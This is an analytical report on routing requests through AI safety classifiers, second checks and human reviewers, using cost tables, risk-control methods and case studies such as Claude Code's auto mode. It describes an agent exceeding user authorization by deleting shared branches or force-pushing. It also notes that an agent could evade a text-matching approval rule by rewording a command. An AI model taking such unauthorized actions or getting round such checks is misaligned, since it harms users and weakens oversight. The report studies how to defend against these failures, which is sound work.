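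This is a version of Chow's rule (Chow, 1970, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the standard form, in which every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c. The classifier decides only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it abstains when the probability that the input is harmful is between 20% and 80%. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the lower end of that range falls, because even a small chance of a miss justifies abstaining.

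The rule needs accurate probabilities near the edges of the band. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class. Routing depends only on whether p is below, inside or above the band, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues train one classifier for each edge and abstain when the two disagree, without estimating p. This helps with overconfident models, but training a classifier to separate requests with a 1% chance of harm from those with a 3% chance still takes many examples.

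Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range of probabilities where review is the best option. Doctors have the same problem when deciding whether to order an imperfect test or treat a patient straight away. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for this decision, one below which testing isn't worthwhile and one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 10% of benign ones. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected harm from review is 2 + 10p + (1 − p), and the range shrinks from 2–80% to about 3–37%. Above 37%, blocking at once has a lower expected harm than review, because the reviewer might let a harmful request through.

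### Four tiers and four actions

The same method works with any number of tiers and actions. The harm values in this table are invented, and one unit could stand for a minor annoyance to a user.

| Action | Tier 1 (safe) | Tier 2 (low) | Tier 3 (medium) | Tier 4 (high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 0 | 5 | 40 | 400 |
| Weaker model | 2 | 2 | 10 | 60 |
| Second check | 4 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
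| Block | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The harm from using the weaker model in tier 4 is 60, because it can still give some dangerous help. The harm from using the second check there is 20, because it sometimes lets a dangerous request through.

Allowing the earlier four-tier request, with probabilities of 46%, 28%, 16% and 10%, has an expected harm of 0 + 1.4 + 6.4 + 40 = 47.8. The next table compares this request with a mostly safe one, whose probabilities are 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%.

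| Action | Four-tier request | Mostly safe request | Mostly safe request with tier 4 at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 47.80 | 5.15 | **1.55** |
| Weaker model | 9.08 | **2.74** | 2.22 |
| Second check | **5.92** | 4.20 | 4.06 |
| Block | 6.44 | 9.44 | 9.53 |

A second check minimises expected harm for the four-tier request, and blocking is best if no check is available. The second check is best only because the tier is uncertain. If the tier were known, another action would always be better, because each column of the cost table has an action that does less harm than a second check.

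The choice between these actions depends more on some harm estimates than on others. Allowing the four-tier request would be a mistake even if allowing a tier 4 request did no harm, since tiers 2 and 3 alone contribute 7.8 units. But if wrongly blocking a safe request did 8 units of harm instead of 10, blocking would be better than the second check. And if using the weaker model did less than about 28 units of harm in tier 4 instead of 60, it would be better than both. An operator could learn more by testing how its fallback model handles dangerous requests than by debating whether a disaster does 400 or 4,000 units of harm.

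### How much depends on the rarest tier

For the mostly safe request, the weaker model has the lowest expected loss. In the last column of the table, 0.9 percentage points of probability are moved from tier 4 to tier 1, and allowing the request becomes the best action. This change happens once the probability of tier 4 falls below about 0.3%. The router therefore has to distinguish a 1% chance of serious harm from a 0.1% chance in requests that look almost the same.

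Checking such a small probability takes many labelled examples. To be 95% confident that tier 4 makes up less than 0.3% of these requests, an operator would need about 1,000 labelled examples with none in tier 4. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds the same difficulty when deciding whether to release a whole model. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, needs at least 915 tests when the harm rate is 1%. The number rises to 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

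An operator can sometimes choose an action knowing only the range in which the risk falls. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends breakeven analysis when regulators know only the upper and lower limits of a quantity. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, if the chance that a request is harmful is between 5% and 60%, the whole range lies inside the 2–80% band, so a reliable reviewer should see the request. A range from 0.1% to 5% extends below the band, so the operator would have to narrow it or use another rule.

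### Who pays for each error

These formulas add together harms and expenses that fall on different people. A false alarm harms the user. A miss usually harms the victim of a scam or an attack, although in cases of self-harm it may harm the user. The operator pays for reviews, and the user has to wait for them.

The operator chooses the numbers but bears only some of the harm, so the threshold that best serves its own interests can be too strict or too lax. Suppose a wrongly blocked user leaves quietly, so the operator loses only 1 of the 10 units, while a miss brings lawsuits and bad publicity that cost it the full 100. Its own best threshold is then about 1%, and it will block many requests that it should allow. If a miss instead hurts strangers who can't trace the harm to the operator, and it loses only 5 units, its best threshold is 67% even if it bears all 10 units of harm from a false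 alarm. It will then allow many requests that it should block.

A total also doesn't show how concentrated the harm is. A thousand false alarms add up to the same total whether they affect a thousand people once each or ten biologists a hundred times each, but the biologists may have to stop using the service. An operator can correct for this by raising C_false alarm for people it has already wrongly blocked, if it finds out about the mistakes.

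Another common mistake is to measure losses from different baselines. Elkan found this in a well-known dataset on German loans. Its cost table lists a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal. A safety team could make a similar mistake by counting a harmful answer as a loss of 100 and a blocked one as a gain of 100. This doubles the penalty for a miss and lowers the threshold from 9% to under 5%.

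Blocking a correctly flagged request can also do harm. If a scripted refusal hurts a person in distress more than a careful answer would, and also annoys everyone flagged by mistake, then blocking is worse than answering carefully whether or not the flag is correct. Elkan calls such an option dominated, and it is never the best choice, however likely the flag is to be correct.

### A cap on misses

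An operator who can't quantify the harm of a missed harmful request can instead limit how often misses happen. For example, it might let through no more than 5% of harmful requests and, within that limit, block as few benign ones as possible. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after two statisticians whose tests also treated the two kinds of error unequally. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) traces those tests to 1928 and 1933 and notes the convention of capping one error at 5%.

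The main objection is that a cap still implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but doesn't make that judgement explicit. Suppose the operator cuts the example classifier's miss rate from 5% to 1%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. Out of a million requests, the stricter setting stops 40 more harmful ones and 39,960 more benign ones. The change makes sense only if a miss is at least 999 times as bad as a false alarm, but the operator could set the cap without knowing that. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) finds a similar problem in data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, where capping one error can leave the other large. It proposes controlling both by leaving some cases undecided, but someone then has to handle those cases.

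Defenders of a cap can reply that it is easy to write into a contract or law, and that an auditor can check it without agreeing on what a disaster costs. The operator can also work out the price the cap implies, as in the example, and reconsider the cap if that price looks absurd.

*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that tuning a classifier's observed error rate to exactly the cap leaves a real chance that the true rate is above it. One response is to require a statistical margin. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* for a general language model acting as the classifier. Such a model may give no usable score, so only the prompt that tells it what to block can be adjusted. Their method writes many candidate prompts, tests them on labelled attacks, and keeps those whose miss rate is below the cap with 90% confidence.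 It then picks the one that lets through the most benign items.

On a test of instructions hidden in documents, a 10% cap gave a prompt that passed 78% of benign items and missed 1% of attacks. A 20% cap gave one that passed 85% and missed 14%, and a 30% cap gave one that passed 89% and missed 18%. The original prompt passed 93% and missed 38%. These caps are far too loose for a catastrophic harm, and the guarantee covers only attacks like those in the labelled set. When an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each attack, the strictest prompt missed no more than 7%, while one chosen for average performance missed 80%. But the strictest prompt ran on an older model and also blocked 42% of benign items.

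Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, instead limited the share of allowed requests that are harmful. They had no reviewers, so the system had to block whenever it was unsure. They tried six limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 model-dataset pairings, some of which involved document filtering rather than safety.

| How they chose the threshold | Cases with a measurable result | Share of those over the limit |
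| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the scores as true probabilities | 250 | 42.0% |
| Stay within the limit on labelled data | 209 | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% |

Learn Then Test checks thresholds in a fixed order, accepts each one only if the labelled data would be unlikely if the system were over the limit, and stops at the first failure. In the other 129 of the 282 cases, it accepted no threshold, which means blocking everything. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases with a 5% limit. However, Learn Then Test isn't always the stricter method. For one model on a moderation dataset, it raised the share of benign requests allowed from 69% to 97% while staying within a 15% limit, because the model's raw scores had been too cautious.

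In the safety datasets, between 44% and 67% of the test items were harmful. In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, allowing everything would meet a 5% limit easily. A useful limit would have to be well below 0.1%. Messoudi and Mansar give the smallest number of labelled, allowed requests that can certify a limit α with an error chance of δ, even if none of them is harmful:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

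With a δ of 10%, a 5% limit requires 45 requests without a harmful one, and a 0.01% limit requires 23,025. The example classifier's true rate is about half the 0.01% limit, but it would have only about a 31% chance of meeting the 23,025-request requirement.

A simpler approach is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) does for its "pessimistic" threshold. The classifier then catches every known harmful example, but this doesn't guarantee that it will catch new attacks, and a single mislabelled example could cause many false alarms. Jawad et al. and Messoudi and Mansar both caution that an average error rate can hide differences between groups of users.

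### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, found a simple correction that keeps the expected miss rate below a cap. It extends conformal prediction, the method for building sets of plausible tiers. For misses, the operator collects n labelled harmful requests and picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap.

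With 1,000 harmful requests and a 5% cap, the threshold may miss up to 49 of them. With fewer than 19 harmful requests, no threshold satisfies the condition at that cap, and the method uses the strictest setting, which for a router means blocking everything. A 0.1% cap needs at least 999 harmful requests.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of labelled data. In a test on finding growths in medical images, with the miss rate capped at 10%, the mean miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded the cap. An operator has only one set of labelled data, so it may prefer Learn Then Test, which limits the chance of exceeding the cap.

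The method also assumes that the loss has an upper limit, that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and that the data are exchangeable. Exchangeable means roughly that the new request was equally likely to appear at any position among the labelled ones.

The miss rate meets the first two conditions. Total cost doesn't meet the second, because false alarms rise as the threshold gets stricter. Harm to distressed people whom the system refuses doesn't meet it either. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the real loss can be almost as high as the maximum, whatever the cap. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes the second condition by proving that the guarantee also holds if the algorithm is stable enough, meaning that small changes in the data hardly change its choice.

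The exchangeability assumption is the greater problem for safety, because attackers change their requests in response to the threshold. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal risk control to data that violate it. This helps when traffic drifts in ways the operator can observe, but it helps less when an attacker is trying to look like an ordinary user, so the operator still needs to test against new attacks.

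### Planning for the worst case

Minimax picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. In the tier cost table, the worst outcomes are 400 for allowing, 60 for the weaker model, 20 for a second check and 10 for blocking. Minimax therefore blocks every request, even one that is 99.99% likely to be safe.

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one for the same tier and minimizes the largest difference in harm. It also favors blocking in the tier table, but it can disagree with minimax when blocking does little good. Suppose an attacker could get nearly the same help from an open model, so a harmful request causes 100 units of harm if the system allows it and 95 if it doesn't. Wrongly blocking a benign request causes 10 units. Minimax leads to blocking, because the worst case is then 95 units instead of 100. Minimax regret favors allowing,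 because allowing causes at most 5 units more harm than the best action, while blocking can cause 10 more. Minimax regret works better here because it counts only harm that the operator can prevent.

Both rules still give a one-in-a-billion outcome the same weight as a likely one. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. Maximin is the same rule as minimax, stated in terms of benefits. The usual defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule reasonable when the chooser can't assign probabilities, has little to gain above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives.

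Few requests to a chatbot meet all three conditions. An operator usually has at least a rough base rate, and ordinary users gain a lot from getting an answer. The conditions best fit a narrow category, such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, which few people need and which could do enormous damage.

An operator who has no probabilities can also treat every risk tier as equally likely. With a 25% chance of each tier, blocking has the lowest expected harm in the table, at 4.25. Sunstein calls this assumption essentially arbitrary. The probabilities also depend on how the operator divides the tiers. Medium and high risk have a combined chance of 50% as separate tiers, but only 33% if the operator merges them.

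### Precaution and irreversible harm

A precautionary rule applies worst-case reasoning only to disasters. Sunstein discusses a version by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who recommends precaution when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bad outcomes are, taking the first gamble for an extra $50 looks foolhardy.

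The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle* sets out the main objection, which is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Blocking also has a worst case, since a refusal could delay a vaccine or leave a hospital open to an attack, and a person in crisis who is refused help might die. Sunstein adds that precaution can eliminate a small chance of an enormous benefit.

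An operator can lift a block later but can't take back instructions it has already given out, which is a partial argument for blocking when the risk is uncertain. When better evidence is on the way, it can make sense to block now and decide later, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Sunstein accepts that delay can turn an unknown probability into a known one, but points out that waiting has downsides, which are hard to estimate for the same reason as the risk. The argument is therefore strongest for a temporary block with a plan for collecting the missing evidence. It is weak for self-harm, where refusing may itself do irreversible damage.

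### Does a catastrophe make every request blockable?

If the cost of a miss is large enough, even expected-cost reasoning seems to favour blocking every request. With a false alarm at 10 units and a miss at a billion, the threshold for blocking rather than allowing a request is a one in 100 million probability of harm, and no classifier can show that a request's risk is below that.

The tier table leads to a more moderate conclusion. With the original costs, the router should stop simply allowing a request that is either tier 1 or tier 4 when the chance of tier 4 is above one in 171. If every tier 4 cost is 1,000 times higher, the cut-off falls to about one in 170,000. The router would then stop simply allowing many virology questions, but a pasta recipe request is probably still well below the cut-off. The enormous cost affects only requests with some credible route to the catastrophe, so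 an operator can limit it to a few subjects and give those their own classifiers.

Philosophers who defend precaution set a similar limit. Hopster describes the widely shared view that a scenario must be minimally plausible before it justifies precautions, which one writer calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Critics can reply that any plausibility cut-off is arbitrary, and that a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per request matters if a service handles a billion requests a day. This reply has force, because the catastrophe would then occur about a thousand times a day. That is a reason to estimate the risk across all traffic rather than dismiss it one request at a time.

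The probability in the formula should be the chance that this answer leads to a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. Blocking a question that any textbook answers prevents almost nothing, even if the person asking has terrible intentions. Suppose one request in 1,000 on a sensitive subject comes from a would-be attacker, one attacker in 1,000 could carry out the plan, and the answer makes the difference for one in 100 of those. The probability to use is then one in 100 million, rather than the one in 1,000 chance that the request comes from an attacker.

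Finally, the operator can judge how bad a harm is by asking how many wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent it. Blocking a million requests to stop one harmful one is worthwhile only if answering that one would be at least as bad as nearly a million wrongful refusals. Many people would accept that trade to prevent a pandemic, but probably not to prevent a stolen password. An operator who treats both as equally catastrophic will block far too many requests.

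## Do second checks and human reviewers resolve the uncertainty?

Second checks and human reviewers resolve only part of the uncertainty. A slower classifier can clear most of a faster one's false alarms, but it also clears some correct flags. Human review works less well in practice than in theory, where the reviewer is usually right and always available. People who approve routine requests all day miss most of the dangerous ones, and uncertain cases can arrive faster than reviewers can handle them.

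### Two classifiers in a row

A common design puts a cheap, fast classifier in front of a slower and more accurate one. Engineers tune the first classifier to flag too much. The second examines only the flagged requests, and the system blocks a request only if both classifiers flag it. The rates then multiply:

overall recall = first classifier's recall × share of its correct flags that the second keeps

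overall false-alarm rate = first classifier's false-alarm rate × share of its false alarms that the second keeps.

The earlier example classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding a second classifier that keeps 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false alarms lowers recall to about 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%. In a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, false alarms fall from 9,990 to 999 and misses rise from 50 to about 98. Nearly half of all flags are now correct, up from under 9%. The second check prevents about 190 false alarms for each extra miss, so it reduces total harm unless a miss is more than about 190 times as bad as a false alarm.

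Recall losses add up as engineers add stages. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017), a paper on advertising prices, gives the example of ten stages that each have 95% recall and a 52% false-alarm rate. Together they have a false-alarm rate of 0.14% but a recall of about 60%.

An operator has to measure the second classifier on requests that the first one flagged. The benign requests among these look dangerous, so a classifier that clears 99% of ordinary traffic may clear far fewer of them. Multiplying the two classifiers' error rates from separate tests gives their combined error rate only if their errors are independent, which is unlikely if they were trained on similar data.

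The second classifier also can't catch anything the first one missed. The design fails open for every request the first stage doesn't flag, so the first stage has to over-flag.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a two-stage classifier replaces the user's approval.

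Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing files inside the project skip the classifier. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier's first stage, which gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage gets the same input and is instructed to reason carefully before deciding.

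| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes to help the user but goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. The second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks. The 17% miss rate comes from a sample of 52 actions, of which about nine were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

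If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous action it lets through. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent is told why it was blocked and usually finds another way to do the task. Wiping a production database could easily be worse than 780 retries, which would favour using the first stage alone.

If it is used alone, false alarms accumulate. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. With an 8.5% false-alarm rate, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. Users with long sessions would soon have to approve prompts again.

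In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without giving it permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Even if more reasoning corrects a hasty reading of the evidence, it can't establish what the user would have agreed to.

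Anthropic also deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps an attacker's hidden instructions away from the classifier. But the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made it up. Still, adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier perform worse on the overeager actions.

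Other kinds of evidence did help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

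### Two-stage checks on chatbots

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activity as the model writes. In December 2025, the Anthropic team ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

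This system's final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, so a very confident probe score can outweigh an uncertain one from the second classifier. The two stages therefore don't have to agree, and the multiplication rule is only a rough guide.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%. The second stage accounts for little of that drop. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a single large classifier with no second stage refused 0.038%, less than the final system. The clearest benefit of using two stages was that the final system needed only about a fortieth of the single classifier's computing power.

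Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a different arrangement, in which a probe for detecting cyberattack requests has two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends only the middle band to a larger model. The larger model can catch a harmful request that the probe alone would have narrowly allowed, which Claude Code's second stage can't do. Neither design rechecks a harmful request that the first stage confidently passes.

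When about 8% of cases went to the larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, possibly because Flash isn't better than the probe on every kind of prompt. On benign cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks, Flash had a false-alarm rate of 14.1%, compared with 6.7% for the probe. On ordinary coding prompts, Flash's rate was lower, at 0.3% compared with 0.7%.

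### Do people catch what classifiers miss?

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement also compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

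Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking a person to approve everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more dangerous commands. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. Letting them overrule the classifier's blocks could have done serious harm, because only 137 commands would have stayed blocked if they had made the same decisions. They would probably have been more careful if the prompt had carried a warning, but the study didn't test that.

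People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A reviewer's accuracy in a short trial may therefore be a poor predictor of their accuracy at the end of a shift.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic didn't report how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error.

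People review commands much better when they expect threats. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew that the game was testing them. They missed a third of the threats on average, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. About a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The players and commands differed from those in Anthropic's study, but the gap suggests that people often recognize a dangerous command when they are looking for one, whereas in real work they see hundreds of harmless prompts and stop looking.

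Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Some of those rejections are surely about taste or design rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands, so an operator may get more from human reviewers by asking them about fewer, larger decisions.

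Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose different modes for different work and another AI model graded the harm.

### Handing the decision back to a person

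Auto mode pauses and prompts the user when the classifier reaches its limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

Repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company, but they can also mean that the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't. Asking the user makes sense because they are often the only one who can tell the difference. However, users normally approve almost everything. These prompts are rarer than routine ones, so users may pay more attention to them, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this because its dangerous commands appeared among ordinary prompts.

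If the classifier gives no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so the system fails closed. In March, if nobody was there to answer a prompt, it ended the whole run after too many blocks. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work. The newer rule keeps one false alarm from ending an overnight run, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more chances to find an action that the classifier allows.

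Users can also choose in advance which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic's configuration guide shows how to require approval for every command that begins with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. The rule matches the text of the command, so the agent can bypass it by writing the same command in another form. A more thorough check has to inspect the full command.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though people in one study stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The recommendation is reasonable if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows that the change is risky, but much less so if the reviews become another prompt that people click through.

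### Learning when to escalate

An operator with human reviewers has to decide which cases to send them. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. They tested it on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages.

The language model could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". The small model then used three kinds of predictors:

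- the probabilities of the possible answers, including the gap between the two most likely ones
- the confidence that the language model stated
- whether it had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers.

The system escalates a case if the predicted chance that the verdict is correct falls below a threshold. Bachar and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes

cost = E × (wrong verdicts trusted) + (R − E) × (wrong verdicts escalated) + R × (correct verdicts escalated),

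where E is the cost of an error and R is the cost of a review. They set R at about 0.64 of E, based on reviewers' pay and the business lost when errors drive customers away. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the best standard measure of uncertainty escalated 331 cases at a reported cost of $132. The combined predictors escalated 148 at a reported cost of $38, a saving of 71%. The savings were generally smaller on the videos, and two of the open models gained nothing.

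The formula overstates these savings because it counts each caught error twice. Escalating a wrong verdict removes the cost E from the first term, and the second term subtracts E again. Elkan warned about this mistake of mixing baselines. The published accuracy scores and escalation counts are enough to recalculate the costs without the double counting. In the table, one unit is the cost of one error.

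| | Never escalate | Escalate by the gap between the top two answers | Escalate by the combined predictors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, texts | 150 | 245 | 140 |
| GPT-4o, videos | 45 | 65 | 49 |

The combined predictors are still much better than the simple gap, but they save only about 7% compared with never escalating in the first row, and they lose money in the second. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalating saves money only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. A safety team would usually face a very different ratio. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a review, escalating saves money once the chance of a miss exceeds 1%, so the team would need predictors that work well near that threshold.

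The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error sent to them. An operator can check this by slipping cases with known answers into the queue, including late in a shift.

The method's two inconclusive answers may be its most useful part. "Inconclusive evidence" means something is missing, such as a video's transcript or a clear image. Bachar and colleagues would send these cases to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" means the written policy doesn't settle the case, and they would use such cases to update the guidelines or retrain the model. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label doesn't distinguish between these two problems. Reviewers given an unclear policy can only guess, and their guesses may differ.

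Removing these answers from the predictors raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. But the experiments measured only how well the answers helped predict errors. They didn't test whether policy updates made later verdicts more consistent, or whether senior reviewers could settle the cases with missing evidence. A senior reviewer who sees the same blurred image as the classifier may not do much better.

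### When the review queue is full

Bachar and colleagues treat the price of a review as fixed, so they don't account for the limit on how many reviews people can do. The example classifier flags 10,940 requests out of a million. If that is one day's traffic and each reviewer handles 480 cases a day, the operator needs 23 reviewers. With 20, the backlog grows by 1,340 cases a day, and after a month a new case would wait more than four days.

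Long waits begin before reviewers are fully busy, because cases arrive unevenly. If one reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour, and arrivals and review times are random, a case takes two minutes on average, including the wait, when the reviewer is busy half the time. It takes ten minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and 100 minutes at 99%. A team that looks efficient because nobody is ever idle will therefore have long delays and no spare capacity if traffic jumps or reviewers become unavailable, as happened to social media platforms in 2020.

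A case in the review queue still needs a default. A system that leaves a post online until someone reviews it fails open, and one that hides the post fails closed. Escalation therefore postpones the choice between the two defaults only until the queue is full.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models this problem mathematically, with the numbers of posts and available reviewers changing over time. Its algorithm balances the harm from posts that nobody reviews, the harm from delay, and the errors of a classifier that learns only from the posts people did review. Sending every uncertain post to reviewers isn't the best policy, because each added post delays the others.

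An operator can account for this by raising the penalty it assigns to each review as the queue fills. In the earlier example, a miss did 100 units of harm, a false alarm did 10 and a perfect review carried a penalty of 2, so review was best for requests with a 2–80% chance of being harmful. If crowding raises the penalty to 5, the range shrinks to 5–50%, and at 8 it shrinks to 8–20%. The router should allow requests below the range and block those above it.

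Sorting the review queue by risk score can waste reviewers' time. In the same example, blocking a request with a 50% chance of being harmful causes 5 units of expected harm. A request with a 9% chance causes about 9 units whether the router blocks or allows it. The second request should go to a reviewer first, even though it is much less likely to be harmful.

An attacker can also fill the queue by sending many borderline requests, either to slip a dangerous one past a fail-open default or to keep legitimate users out under a fail-closed one. Limiting how many reviews one account can trigger reduces both risks, but less so if the attacker has many accounts.

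Operators need to keep some review capacity for random samples of unflagged traffic, since the queue leaves out the harmful requests that the classifier missed. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the related task of testing whether the share of bad items in a population is above a limit. In their simulations, combining AI judgements with selective human checks cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of AI alone or people alone. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive.

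## What happens downstream when a single classifier misfires or goes silent?

A classifier's mistake affects everything that depends on its output. If a router misses a harmful request, the safeguards behind it never run. If the classifier stops responding, it can take down services that have little to do with safety, as a bot detector did at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. And if a company records flags for each account, a few false alarms can disrupt a user's later work.

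### The router's ceiling

Suppose a router has 95% recall and sends every request it flags through three safeguards, each of which misses 20% of harmful requests. If the safeguards' errors are independent, all three miss the same harmful request 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. The share of harmful requests that gets through the whole system is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

If the safeguards ran on every request, only 0.8% of harmful requests would get through. About 87% of the harmful requests that get past the routed system never reach a safeguard. As with two classifiers in a row, later steps cannot catch what the first one missed.

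| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through |
| --- | --- |
| Three safeguards that always run | 0.8% |
| Three safeguards behind a router with 95% recall | 5.8% |
| Six safeguards behind the same router | 5.0% |
| Three safeguards behind a router with 99% recall | 1.8% |
| One safeguard that always runs, two behind the 95% router | 1.8% |

Doubling the number of safeguards hardly helps, because the overall miss rate can't fall below the router's 5%. Running one mediocre safeguard on all traffic helps as much as cutting the router's misses by four-fifths, and is probably easier.

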